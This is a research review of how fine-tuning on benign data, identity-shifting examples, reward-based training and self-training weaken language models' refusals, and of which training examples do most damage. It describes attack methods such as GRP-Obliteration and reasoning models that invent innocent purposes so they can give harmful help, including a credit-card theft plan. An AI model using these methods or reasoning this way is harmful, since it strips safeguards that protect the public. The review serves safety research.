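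The effect of fine-tuning on refusals is also harder to isolate in models that reason before answering. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned one, a version of Llama trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, but left it out of their main results. After training on instructions, it almost stopped writing out its reasoning, so any change in its compliance could come from the missing reasoning, weaker refusals, or both. Fraser and colleagues cite work suggesting that data meant to improve reasoning can damage safety more than ordinary instructions do.

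### Are poor training settings to blame?

*Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (Kim, Kwak and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the damage is avoidable. It doesn't dispute that harmless data can weaken refusals, but it attributes most of the damage to how researchers run the training.

Fine-tuning changes the weights in many small steps. In its simplest form, one step is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i \in B} \nabla \ell_i(\theta_t)$$

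where θ<sub>*t*</sub> is the set of weights at step *t*, and *B* is a batch of training examples. The gradient ∇ℓ<sub>*i*</sub> is the direction in which the loss on example *i* rises fastest, so the minus sign makes the step go downhill. The learning rate, α, sets the size of the step. A high learning rate moves the weights a long way at once. A small batch makes each step depend on just a few examples, so the direction is more erratic.

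Kim and colleagues think of the original model as sitting in a "safety basin", a region of possible weights in which refusals survive. Large or erratic fine-tuning steps can move the model out of it. They think the region in which ordinary skills survive is wider, so a model can lose its refusals while doing well on ordinary tasks. To test this, they added random noise to a model's weights. At a certain level of noise the refusals disappeared, while performance on ordinary tasks declined only slowly. They also found that models whose weights had moved farther during fine-tuning tended to comply with more harmful requests.

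With the standard settings in their main experiment, Llama-2-7b-Chat had an ASR of 16.0% after fine-tuning on Dolly and 18.5% after fine-tuning on Alpaca. Careful tuning of the learning rate, batch size and similar settings reduced these to 4.6% and 8.1%. The model also kept most of its ability to follow ordinary instructions. Its score on this rose slightly for Dolly and fell slightly for Alpaca. Repeatedly averaging the new weights with earlier ones, which keeps the model closer to where it started, lowered the ASR to about 3% for both datasets.

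These ASR figures come from phrase matching, and the improvement looks smaller by another measure. After Dolly, the tuned settings lowered the average harm score from 1.59 to 1.34, where 1 is the safest. Other models improved a lot but recovered less of their safety. On the same kind of harmful request, the ASR after Dolly fell from 63.5% to 13.3% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 49.0% to 18.3% for Phi-3. For requests written as jailbreaks, Llama-2's ASR fell only from 57.5% to 48.9%. Part of the gain may have come from the models becoming more cautious in general, since all three did worse on complicated but harmless prompts with the tuned settings.

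Qi and colleagues also found in 2023 that higher learning rates and smaller batches generally did more damage. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025), which used specially selected harmless examples, reports that harmfulness rose with the learning rate and then levelled off. Batch size had a less regular effect there, with the most damage at intermediate sizes.

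*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports that training meant to make models resist jailbreaks made them easier to jailbreak. No learning rate across a twentyfold range made them safer overall, and the damage affected models with 12 billion to 14 billion parameters as well as smaller ones. This is only weak evidence against Kim and colleagues, because the training data were not ordinary harmless instructions and because a learning rate can reduce damage without making a model safer than it was before training.

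The stronger objection is that data matter even when the settings stay the same. Cao and colleagues used one LoRA recipe for all five datasets, and Llama-3.1-8B complied with at least a third of harmful requests after training on any of the instruction datasets but almost none after training on mathematics. Kim and colleagues' own results also varied by dataset. Llama-2's ASR was at most 0.2% after training on a third instruction collection, ORCA, but above 15% after Dolly or Alpaca in the same comparison. ORCA resembled safety training data slightly more than the other two did, but the resemblance was so faint that Kim and colleagues doubted it fully explained the difference.

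Careful training can also cause the problem. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 on Alpaca using the officially recommended settings, and the share of fully compliant answers still rose to 16.1%.

Cao and colleagues didn't try a range of settings, so their results can't show how much of the damage better choices would have prevented. A comparison with *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) suggests it could be a lot. Wang, Hu and colleagues trained the same model, Llama-3.1-8B, on 1,000 examples from a cleaned version of Alpaca. The trained model's average harm score was 1.13 on AdvBench, the source of most of Cao and colleagues' harmful requests. Anything other than a clear refusal scores at least 2, so at most 13% of the answers were not clear refusals. Cao and colleagues found compliance of 34% to 59% after training on ordinary Alpaca. The two experiments differ in the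 version of the data, the number of examples, the training settings and the judge, so we can't attribute the gap to settings alone, but it shows that two reasonable-looking tests of Alpaca on Llama-3.1-8B can give very different results.

The theory in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (2025) treats the loss of safety as a trade-off with the new skills a model gains. In one case, where training has to keep the weights close to the original ones, the trade-off depends on how sensitive the model is to small changes in its weights. This is compatible with a safety basin, although the theory may seem to contradict Kim and colleagues. If refusals survive only close to the original weights, a gentle training run may preserve most of them, but a task that requires a larger change will still put them at risk.

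The evidence suggests that training settings affect how far the weights move, while the data affect whether that movement weakens refusals. Kim and colleagues are probably right that many published figures overstate how much careful training would weaken refusals, but their results do not show that careful training makes every harmless dataset safe.

### Harmless examples that teach obedience

Fine-tuning on Alpaca or Dolly weakens refusals by accident. In 2023, Qi and colleagues introduced a deliberate attack, identity-shifting data, that also avoids harmful answers. The examples train a model to take on the identity of an assistant that always obeys, and to carry out ordinary requests in that role. The attacker hopes this obedience will extend to harmful requests.

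In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that harmless training data could weaken refusals. After training on ten harmless examples of an obedient identity, the share of fully compliant answers rose from 0% to as much as 87.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 72.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat. GPT-3.5 Turbo needed more training than Llama-2, and its rate was only 7.3% after three passes through the examples. The researchers also reminded the models of the obedient identity during the test. That reminder didn't get past the original models' refusals, so the training clearly mattered, but the results don't show how the fine-tuned models would behave without it.

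Later results are much less consistent. Kim and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 45.8% on Llama-2 with standard settings and 0% with tuned ones. The model scored only 3.0 out of 10 on ordinary instructions in both cases, so the tuned settings restored its refusals without making it more useful.

Wang and colleagues found that identity-shifting data had almost no effect on three newer models, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. On three sets of harmful requests, the average harm score after training on this data was never more than 0.3 points above the score after training on cleaned Alpaca, and for Llama-3.1-8B it was sometimes lower. Training on openly harmful examples gave scores between 3.2 and 4.7 on the same tests. Developers may have made newer models more resistant to this kind of role-play, or the attack may depend heavily on the training settings and the wording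 of the test.

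## Which harmless examples do the most damage?

An attacker has to write identity-shifting examples, but ordinary datasets also contain examples that weaken refusals far more than others. Researchers have tried to find them by looking for harmless examples that resemble harmful ones, examples that are unusual for the model, and requests that the model would initially have refused. Experiments support all three approaches. There is also evidence that, under some conditions, almost any hundred examples are enough to weaken refusals.

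### Resemblance to harmful examples

*What is in Your Safe Data?* (He, Xia and Henderson, 2024) filtered openly harmful content out of Alpaca and Dolly, ranked the remaining examples by how closely they resembled harmful ones, and trained Llama-2-7b-Chat on the 100 closest.

They measured resemblance in two ways. One compares representations, using the last layer's vector at the end of each answer. The other compares gradients, which show how training on an example would change the weights. Write ℓ<sub>*z*</sub> for the loss on a harmless example and ℓ<sub>*h*</sub> for the loss on a harmful one. After one small training step on the harmless example, with learning rate α, the loss on the harmful one falls by approximately

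$$\ell_h(\theta)-\ell_h(\theta') \approx \alpha\,\nabla \ell_z(\theta)\cdot\nabla \ell_h(\theta)$$

The product on the right is positive when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. Training on the harmless example then also makes the harmful answer more likely, even if the two texts appear to have nothing in common. The formula covers a single step from the original weights, so it becomes less accurate as training goes on.

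Closeness to harmful answers was a poor guide by itself. When He and colleagues used gradients to rank Alpaca examples this way, the 100 lowest-ranked did about as much damage (53.1% ASR) as the 100 highest-ranked (46.6%). The ranking was much better when they also measured each example's closeness to refusals of the same harmful requests and subtracted that from the score. The ASR was then 3.8% for the lowest-ranked examples and 66.5% for the highest-ranked.

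A small example shows why the subtraction could help. Suppose the harmful answers have an average gradient of (1, 2) and the refusals (−1, 2). The second coordinate is the same in both, perhaps because the requests are the same. A harmless example with gradient (0, 1) scores 2 against both the harmful answers and the refusals, so it favors neither. One with gradient (1, 0) scores 1 against the harmful answers and −1 against the refusals, so it favors compliance. The first example ranks higher if only the harmful-answer score is used, but subtracting the refusal score gives it 0 and the second example 2.

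The table shows the ASR for Llama-2-7b-Chat, averaged over five training runs. He et al. counted an answer as a successful attack only if GPT-3.5 gave it the maximum harm score of 5.

| Training data | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 13.0% | 8.2% |
| 100 closest in representation | 71.0% | 31.8% |
| 100 closest in gradient | 66.5% | 53.3% |
| Whole dataset | 34.6% | 44.8% |

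Training on 100 openly harmful examples gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 65.8%, so the selected Alpaca examples did as much damage as harmful ones. Selecting examples by gradient also gave more consistent results than selecting them by representation. On GSM8K, the representation ranking was reversed, with an ASR of 18.3% for the 100 closest examples and 47.3% for the 100 most distant.

Many of the selected examples were lists or mathematics. To test whether the formats themselves mattered, He and colleagues randomly picked 100 list examples and 100 mathematics examples from Alpaca. The ASR was 39.4% for lists and 56.3% for mathematics, compared with 13.0% for a random mix. They also rewrote the answers in randomly chosen examples as lists, which raised the ASR to 55.5%. This last test is the most convincing because the requests stayed the same. Lists may have this effect partly because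 they begin very differently from refusals.

The finding about mathematics has not held up well on the newer models that Cao and colleagues fine-tuned, where GSM8K usually had little effect.

Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, tested gradient resemblance on a much larger scale, by removing examples instead of selecting them. They scored all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a collection for training chat models, and left out the 20% closest to unsafe answers. Qwen, Llama and Olmo models trained on the rest were harder to jailbreak than models trained on the full collection, with the ASR falling by up to 22%. The automated jailbreak adds specially optimized text to a request, so the result doesn't show how the models would respond to plain harmful requests. The removed examples included some that few people would pick out as dangerous, such as failed attempts to use software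 tools, arithmetic word problems and plain coding tasks.

### Unusual examples

The resemblance score needs a set of harmful examples for comparison. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, by Guan, Hu and colleagues, describes a score that doesn't. It measures how much a training step on an example would reduce the loss on that same example. Replacing the harmful example in the formula above with the harmless one gives

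$$\ell_z(\theta)-\ell_z(\theta') \approx \alpha\,\lVert\nabla \ell_z(\theta)\rVert^2$$

This quantity, called self-influence, depends only on the length of the gradient. It tends to be large when the model would have answered very differently, so statisticians and engineers use it to find outliers such as mislabeled data. Guan and colleagues reasoned that safety training keeps a model within a familiar range of behavior, and that unusual examples might push it outside that range.

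More than 90% of the examples first selected by the score had exceptionally short answers, and a model trained on them also became terse. It might respond to a harmful request with a single word, which counts as compliance but gives the user little help. Guan and colleagues therefore adjusted the score to give more weight to longer answers.

They trained Llama-2-7b-Chat on the 100 examples with the highest adjusted scores and measured the average harm score on the 330 harmful instructions that Qi and colleagues used. It was 3.47 for examples from Alpaca and 3.71 for examples from Dolly, compared with 1.13 and 1.21 for random examples. Selecting examples by He and colleagues' resemblance score worked about equally well in the same experiment, giving 3.52 for Alpaca and 3.40 for Dolly.

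Guan and colleagues selected the outliers using only Llama-2-7b-Chat, but these examples also weakened refusals in six other models, including Llama-2-70B and models from the Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families. Training on 100 examples made Llama-2-7b-Chat worse at ordinary conversation, but random examples harmed this ability at least as much as the outliers did.

Self-influence measures how strongly training on an example changes the model, but not the direction of that change. An unusual poem and an unusual answer to a medical question could have equally large gradients but different effects on refusals. The score's success on Llama-2 therefore doesn't show what the model learned from the outliers.

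### Requests the model would have refused

Wang, Hu and colleagues propose that the damage an example does depends on the change in behavior it demands. In harmful fine-tuning, a model learns to answer requests it would have refused. A harmless request can cause the same change if the model wrongly refuses it at first, perhaps because the wording sounds dangerous. The model may then learn to refuse less in general, including when a request is harmful.

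To test this, they inserted words associated with danger into harmless requests and kept the original harmless answers. They varied the number and position of these words, then trained Llama-3.1-8B on each version. In each pair of figures in the table, the first is the share of these requests that the model refused before training, and the second is the ASR on separate harmful requests after training.

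| Position of the words | One word | Two words | Four words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the request | 100% → 13% | 81% → 9% | 100% → 17% |
| End of the request | 72% → 9% | 64% → 6% | 94% → 5% |
| Scattered | 33% → 11% | 43% → 32% | 91% → 69% |

The most telling comparison is between the two lower rows with four words, which used the same words and answers. Before training, the model refused almost the same share of requests, 94% and 91%. After training, the ASR was 5% when the words were at the end and 69% when they were scattered.

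Wang, Hu and colleagues attribute the difference to a shortcut. If the alarming words always come at the end, the model can learn to ignore that part of the request and otherwise refuse as before. If the words are scattered, this simple rule doesn't work, so the model has to become less inclined to refuse. Consistent with this explanation, a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, trained with the words at the end complied with more harmful requests early in training and then largely recovered, as if it had learned the shortcut late.

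The evidence for the shortcut is still indirect. Wang, Hu and colleagues tried to measure in advance whether a dataset offers one, but their measure didn't distinguish between the versions, so for now they infer the shortcut from the result it is supposed to explain. They also ran each version only once. A difference of 64 percentage points is unlikely to be chance, but smaller ones might be. For instance, using two scattered words instead of one raised initial refusals by only 10 points but nearly tripled the ASR.

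A second experiment varied the initial refusals more directly, using four versions of the same 100 requests with the same harmless answers. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B refused 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% of them. After training, its average harm scores were 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03 respectively, compared with 1.00 for the original requests. Each version was also run only once, but the steady rise is what the account predicts.

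In the main experiment, three models were trained on 1,000 harmless requests rewritten to make refusal more likely. The table gives average harm scores on AdvBench.

| Model | Ordinary data | He and colleagues' 100 examples | Rewritten requests | Harmful data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.04 | 1.20 | 2.56 | 4.74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.13 | 1.59 | 2.82 | 4.64 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.00 | 1.04 | 2.08 | 4.59 |

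The rewritten requests did much more damage than ordinary data or the examples selected by resemblance, but much less than harmful data. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B had openly refused only about a third of these requests. Most of the others had made a refusal more likely without causing one.

Rewriting alone doesn't explain the result. In a longer training run on Llama-3.2-3B, ordinary paraphrases raised the harm score only to 1.27, compared with 2.47 for the requests designed to prompt refusals. Training also didn't disrupt Llama-3.1-8B's behavior in general, since the model refused 3.0% of ordinary requests before training and 3.5% after.

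Wang, Hu and colleagues accept that an important control failed to settle whether the move from refusing to answering causes the damage. If it does, training on the same requests paired with refusals should leave the model safe. This training gave an ASR of zero, but only because the model had become far too cautious, refusing all ordinary requests in one version of the test and two thirds of them in another.

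Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, start from a similar idea but use the model's internal representations. They compare its representations of compliant answers and refusals to find a direction associated with compliance, then score each training example by how far it would shift the model in that direction. In Alpaca and Dolly, the riskiest examples by this score tended to be open-ended questions with long answers, whereas He and colleagues found lists and mathematics, so which examples look dangerous depends partly on the score used.

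### Why counting refusals overstates the harm

Wang, Hu and colleagues also varied the share of rewritten requests in a set of 1,000 harmless examples. As that share rose from 10% to 100%, the ASR of Llama-3.2-3B went from 11% to 94%. The average harm score rose only from 1.33 to 2.47 on the scale from 1 to 5, so the 94% ASR does not indicate a complete loss of safety.

This ASR came from phrase matching. If the 6% of answers that contained a stock refusal phrase all scored 1, the other 94% would have averaged about 2.6, which is closer to a warning or some general information than to full help with the request. Some of those answers scored 5, so the average includes both useless and seriously harmful answers.

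Models with nearly the same ASR can also have different harm scores, so ASR alone can make them look equally unsafe. When the team mixed the rewritten requests with different amounts of ordinary dialogue summaries, one resulting model had an ASR of 95% and a harm score of 2.43, while another had an ASR of 96% and a harm score of 1.90.

### Similarity to the original safety training

The effect of an example may also depend on how the model learned to refuse. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) suspected that fine-tuning weakens refusals more when its data resemble the data used for safety training. Developers rarely publish their safety data, so the team did its own safety training on Llama-2 base models. They trained some versions on safety examples similar to a later fine-tuning task and others on dissimilar examples.

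They then fine-tuned these models on Alpaca or on dialogue summaries. In all eight comparisons, the models whose safety data had been dissimilar to the task gave fewer unsafe answers, by 3 to just over 10 percentage points. Several of these differences are small enough individually to be chance. The amount of safety data mattered more. After training on Alpaca, the 7-billion-parameter model gave unsafe answers to 39.7% of harmful requests when it had learned from 5,000 dissimilar safety examples, and to 32.3% with the full set of about 7,800.

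Hsiung and colleagues also found that harmless examples can do more damage when they closely resemble one another. They sorted the Alpaca dataset into 20 groups by representation and trained Llama-2-7b-Chat on 100 examples from a group of list requests. The model then gave unsafe answers to 56.3% of harmful requests, compared with 40.7% after training on the 100 examples closest to harmful ones. They found a similar gap with the Dolly dataset. The team concludes that the model fits too narrowly to uniform data and loses its earlier training.

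This is hard to reconcile with the shortcut account, which suggests that an obvious common feature should help a model confine what it learns. But the Alpaca group consisted of lists, so the experiment can't separate the effect of uniformity from that of the list format.

### Evidence that the choice of examples matters less

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Safety Routing Breaks* that fine-tuning on almost anything disturbs the model's last layers, where it turns its recognition of a harmful request into a refusal. If so, the damage doesn't come from a few special examples, and leaving out the riskiest ones shouldn't protect the model.

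The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) for Llama-3.1-8B and two versions of it with extra safety training, after each was fine-tuned on 100 examples from Alpaca. The examples were chosen at random, from the bottom of a ranking that followed He and colleagues, or from the bottom of one that followed Guan and colleagues.

| Starting model | Random examples | Lowest resemblance | Lowest outlier score |
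|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| With 256 extra safety examples | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| With about 10,000 extra safety examples | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

Guo and colleagues describe the damage from high-ranked, low-ranked and random examples as comparable, but their figures don't quite support that. The low-ranked examples did less damage than random ones in five of the six comparisons, by 9 to 29 points, and there are no figures for the high-ranked ones. Elsewhere they say more cautiously that the choice of examples affects how severe the damage is, but not whether it occurs. That conclusion is well supported, since even the supposedly safest examples raised the ASR above 50%.

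Guo and colleagues' test of resemblance was also weaker than it looks. As they describe it, their ranking measured closeness to harmful examples without subtracting closeness to refusals. Earlier work by He and colleagues had found that the lowest-ranked examples in this version were as damaging as the highest-ranked. Only the version with the subtraction found examples that left Llama-2 nearly as safe as before. It is unknown whether those examples would also have been safe for Llama-3.1-8B.

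### What could explain the disagreement?

How much the choice of examples matters depends partly on how much damage random ones do. In experiments on Llama-2-7b-Chat, 100 random examples from Alpaca hardly weakened refusals, so choosing more damaging examples could make a large difference. On Llama-3.1-8B, random examples already raised the ASR to 76%, which left little room for selection to raise it further.

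This gap has several possible causes. He and colleagues trained Llama-2 with much the same settings, so the settings alone can't explain it. The models and judges also differed. He and colleagues counted only answers with the maximum harm score, while Guo and colleagues counted any answer that their judge considered unsafe.

The type of fine-tuning can matter even more than the choice of examples. When Guo and colleagues trained all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B on 100 Alpaca examples, the attack success rate (ASR) rose from 6.2% to 75.4%, whereas training with LoRA lowered it from 6.2% to 2.4%. Full fine-tuning with these settings evidently damaged much more than refusals, since the model's score on a broad knowledge test also fell from 68.6% to 55.0%. LoRA barely changed that score, but the ASR with LoRA still reached 44.8% after 5,000 examples.

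Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare the scores most directly in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*. They used each score to rank the examples in Alpaca and Dolly, then trained three models with LoRA on sets of 1,000 examples from different parts of the ranking. They also tested a new score, which compares an example's effect with the total change in a model's weights after a full course of training on harmful data, then subtracts a similar comparison with safety training. Each cell below gives the ASR for the highest-ranked set, then for the lowest-ranked.

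| Model and dataset | Gradient resemblance | Outlier score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Dolly | 3%, 16% | 48%, 21% | 71%, 3% |
| Qwen3-8B, Alpaca | 2%, 6% | 3%, 26% | 51%, 3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Dolly | 57%, 17% | 23%, 28% | 80%, 5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Alpaca | 33%, 27% | 77%, 39% | 66%, 0% |
| Llama-2-7B, Dolly | 22%, 12% | 3%, 2% | 45%, 0% |
| Llama-2-7B, Alpaca | 5%, 6% | 4%, 5% | 30%, 0% |

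A useful score should give a high first figure and a low second one. Gradient resemblance and the outlier score each put the more damaging set first in only three of the six cases, which is no better than guessing. Both worked well on Llama-2 in the original studies, so a change of model can't fully explain this. The number of examples may also contribute. Guan and colleagues found that the damage peaked at around 50 to 100 selected examples and then declined, probably because larger selections include more examples that have little effect.

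The new score separated the sets much better in every case. This supports the idea that resemblance matters, but suggests that a single step from the original weights is a poor way to measure it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues designed both the score and the test, so an independent comparison would be more convincing. Chance may also explain some of the irregular results, since Cao and colleagues' repeated runs on the same data differed so much.

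Some of the highest-ranked examples may have looked slightly unsafe, even though they came from datasets that people generally treat as harmless. In the same comparison, a model trained to rate the safety of text separated the extremes almost as well as the new score, using only the text of each example. The average gap between the highest- and lowest-ranked sets was 44 points for the text rating and 50 for the new score.

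The new score's rankings carried over to other models. When Qwen3-8B was fine-tuned on examples ranked with Llama-3.1-8B, the ASR was 43% for the highest-ranked examples and 2% for the lowest. When the team trained all of Qwen3-8B's weights, using a much lower learning rate than Guo and colleagues had, the ranking still held, but the highest-ranked 1,000 examples raised the ASR to only 11%.

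## What happens when a model trains on its own outputs?

Self-training replaces examples like those in Alpaca and Dolly with text from the model itself. This alone gives the model no reason to refuse less. For a request *x*, write *p*<sub>θ</sub>(*y* | *x*) for the probability that a model with weights θ gives the answer *y*. If the model trains on its own unselected answers, the average direction of the first training step is

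$$\sum_y p_\theta(y\mid x)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(y\mid x) = \nabla\sum_y p_\theta(y\mid x) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

The probabilities a model assigns to its possible answers always add up to 1, so if it trains on its own answers without any selection or alteration, the average update is zero. Chance can still make the model drift, but a consistent change requires something that selects or alters the answers, such as a reward that favors some answers, a filter that removes others, or an extra instruction that is present when the model generates answers but absent when it trains on them. Depending on this influence, self-training can weaken or strengthen refusals.

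### A reward instead of a written answer

In reinforcement learning, scores determine which of its own outputs a model learns to favor. *GRP-Obliteration* (Russinovich, Cai and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) deliberately used this to attack 15 open-weight models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, including versions of Llama, Qwen, Gemma and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. The smallest version of the attack uses one harmful request and no prewritten answer. The model generates several answers, a second model scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. This method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), is normally used by developers to improve reasoning. A penalty for moving too far from the original model helps preserve its ordinary skills.

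The attacker rewards harmful answers instead of writing or collecting them. This requires control over the reward and the training process, and the ability to recognize a harmful answer. Unlike SSRA, this attack produces harmful text during training, because the model writes harmful answers as its refusals weaken and then learns from them.

Russinovich and colleagues score each attack by multiplying its attack success rate by the share of the model's original utility that remains. Training on the single request gave an average score of 79% across the 15 models, and training on a larger set of harmful requests gave only 81%. An older method that removes a "refusal direction" from a model's weights averaged 69%.

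GPT-OSS-20B's attack success rate rose from zero to more than 90% on three collections of harmful requests, but to only 46% on StrongREJECT. Its average utility on six ordinary tests hardly changed, but its score for following precise instructions fell from 69% to 59%.

The damage also spread far beyond the subject of the training request, which was fairly mild. On SORRY-Bench, a test with 440 unsafe requests in 44 categories, GPT-OSS-20B's overall ASR rose from 13% to 93%, and no category ended below 60%. Each category has only ten requests, so the per-category figures are rough.

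The same approach had a much narrower effect on an image generator. Training it on requests for sexual images raised the share of harmful images on that subject from 56% to nearly 90%, but violent and disturbing images showed smaller, less consistent increases. Russinovich and colleagues suggest that language models have a general tendency to refuse, which training can remove all at once. An image model may first have to learn visual content it lacks.

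### Self-training without an attacker

Developers also use self-training to make models better at mathematics and programming. In a method called Absolute Zero, one model alternates between writing coding problems and solving them. The reward depends only on the problems and their solutions, so it doesn't penalize a training step that weakens refusals.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after several kinds of self-training. The Absolute Zero models all became less safe, even though their self-generated data contained nothing explicitly harmful. Safety declined gradually in runs of 200 steps. Brief safety training afterward raised one model's share of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before self-training.

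Several of these models were base models, which had not gone through a developer's full safety training, so their decline is weak evidence about learned refusals. A computer-use agent in the same study gives a clearer example. After self-training, it carried out harmful instructions it had previously refused and no longer avoided phishing sites.

In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, Liu, Fu and Ho (2026) started with three chat models that refused harmful requests. They used two self-training methods, Absolute Zero and one aimed at mathematical reasoning, and measured refusals on 520 harmful requests. Over 500 steps, refusal rates fell from 96–99% to roughly 70–75%. With the mathematics method, Qwen3-4B went from 99.0% to 69.9%, Gemma-2-2B from 98.7% to 75.4%, and Llama-3.2-1B from 96.2% to 72.1%. Refusal rates fell by 15 to 20 percentage points in the first 200 steps.

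Liu and colleagues call this an inherent risk of unconstrained self-training, but three models with at most 4 billion parameters are limited evidence for such a broad claim. Still, the decline was similar in all three models and with both methods, so it is unlikely to be the result of one unusual training run.

Better reasoning also doesn't seem to require this loss of safety. Liu and colleagues found that less than 2% of a model's internal features affect refusals. When they penalized changes to these features during self-training, the models still refused over 95% of harmful requests and improved at their tasks about as much as before. They report that the models refused fewer than 18% of harmless requests, which could still be a serious nuisance.

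### Reasoning that ends in compliance

Models that write out their reasoning can also become less safe after training on subjects such as mathematics and programming. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2026) compared nine open-weight reasoning models with the models they were trained from. On StrongREJECT, the attack success rate (ASR) was below 5% for the original models and between 60% and 95% for the reasoning models.

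In many cases, the models made up an innocent purpose in their written reasoning that the user had never mentioned. When asked for a plan to steal customers' credit card details, one model noted that this was a serious crime, suggested that the user might be a security professional testing a store's defenses, and gave a plan. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking. It appeared in roughly 20% to 60% of the successful cases, depending on the model, so the rest must have other causes.

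The models could still recognize harmful requests. When asked to classify the StrongREJECT requests, three of them labelled 95% to 99% as unsafe. By contrast, the Microsoft attack lowered Gemma-3-12B's average rating of how harmful 100 requests were from 7.97 to 5.96 on a scale from 0 to 9. The two tests used different questions, but their results suggest that a model can stop refusing with or without a large change in how it judges requests.

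Yong and Bach also tested whether the excuses contributed to the model's compliance or merely accompanied it. In 102 cases, they regenerated the sentence containing the excuse until the excuse was gone, leaving the earlier reasoning unchanged. The original sentences moved the model's internal representations toward compliance and away from harmfulness, while the replacements had almost no effect, which is good evidence that the excuses contribute to the change.

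Only some of the nine models had trained on their own outputs through reinforcement learning. Others had learned from reasoning that another model wrote, so self-jailbreaking isn't specific to self-training. The attack success rate may also overstate the danger, because the threshold for success was a harm score of only 2 out of 5.

Adding 50 examples of careful reasoning about safety to one model's training data raised its refusal rate above 95%. In about 37% of its safe responses, the model still made an excuse in its reasoning but refused anyway.

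### Agents that learn without changing their weights

An AI agent can also learn from its own outputs without fine-tuning, by storing notes about past tasks and reading the relevant ones before a new task. This shows that self-generated text can change an agent's behavior even when its weights stay the same.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, gave seven models notes from harmless tasks only, then tested them on harmful tasks. The attack success rate (ASR) rose for every model in all three tests, by 6 to 14 percentage points on a set of web-browsing tasks, 3 to 12 points on household tasks, and 2 to 7 points on another set of web tasks. On the first set, it rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

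To check whether longer prompts were the cause, Zhao and colleagues replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o's attack success rate on the browsing tasks was 38% with these instructions and 51% with notes that it kept collecting during use, so the content of the notes mattered. Most of the notes described how to complete a task, and none gave an example of when to stop.

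Some of the increase comes from greater competence rather than weaker refusals. In the household tests, 18% to 39% of the changes from safe to unsafe behavior occurred because the notes helped an agent format its output correctly. In those cases, the agent had previously failed at the task without refusing it.

Notes about refusing harmful tasks reduced the damage, but they also made agents refuse harmless tasks. Shao and colleagues found a larger loss of safety in a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B. After the agent summarized strategies from ordinary programming work, its refusal rate for harmful coding requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. The attack success rate rose by much less, from 0.6% to 20.6%, because many of the answers that replaced refusals failed to cause harm.

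### Recursive self-distillation

Self-distillation trains a model to behave without an extra piece of text as it would behave with that text. The same model has two roles. As the teacher, it sees a request *x* and the extra text *c*, while as the student it sees only the request. At each position *t* of an answer *y*, training moves the student's probabilities for the next token toward the teacher's by reducing

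$$L(\theta)=\sum_t D\big(p_{\bar\theta}(\cdot\mid x,c,y_{<t}),\;p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

Here *y*<sub><*t*</sub> is the part of the answer before position *t*, and *D* is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they match. The teacher's weights, θ̄, stay fixed within a training step. In the recursive version, the teacher takes on the student's new weights after each step.

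In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) found that training a model on its own outputs can remove refusals even if the extra text is harmless and the first answers are safe. They propose that the text slightly changes how answers begin, and that repeated rounds of training amplify the change.

Suppose a model initially complies 1% of the time, and the extra text multiplies the odds of complying by 1.65. With that text, a teacher with fixed weights complies about 1.6% of the time, and the student stops changing once it matches that rate. If each student becomes the next teacher, the odds rise by the same factor every round, and after ten complete rounds the model complies about 60% of the time. In the experiments, each round moved the student only a small step toward the teacher, so the same growth would take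 more rounds.

The example doesn't explain the direction of the change. When the original models received the harmless texts along with harmful requests, their compliance stayed the same or fell. Repeating that same effect over many rounds would not increase compliance. Either the text's effect must change as the model changes, or small shifts in wording must matter in a way that the initial compliance rate doesn't show.

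### How large the effect is

The main experiments used Qwen3-14B and Phi-4-14B with 20 harmful requests. Qwen3 refused nearly all of them at first. Phi-4 more often steered the user toward something harmless, and a few of its answers partly engaged with the subject. The extra text was a word of praise, an irrelevant remark or, as a control, an instruction not to help.

With praise, Qwen3's compliance on SORRY-Bench rose from 31% to 97%, and Phi-4's rose from 26% to 94%. The irrelevant remark raised Phi-4's compliance to as much as 89%. In these runs, the model wrote each training answer with the extra text in its context. When the model wrote the answers without that text, and the text was used only to calculate the teacher's probabilities, compliance after praise was lower, between 47% and 57%. The models did as well as before on school mathematics and following precise instructions, so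 ordinary tests would not have revealed the loss of refusals.

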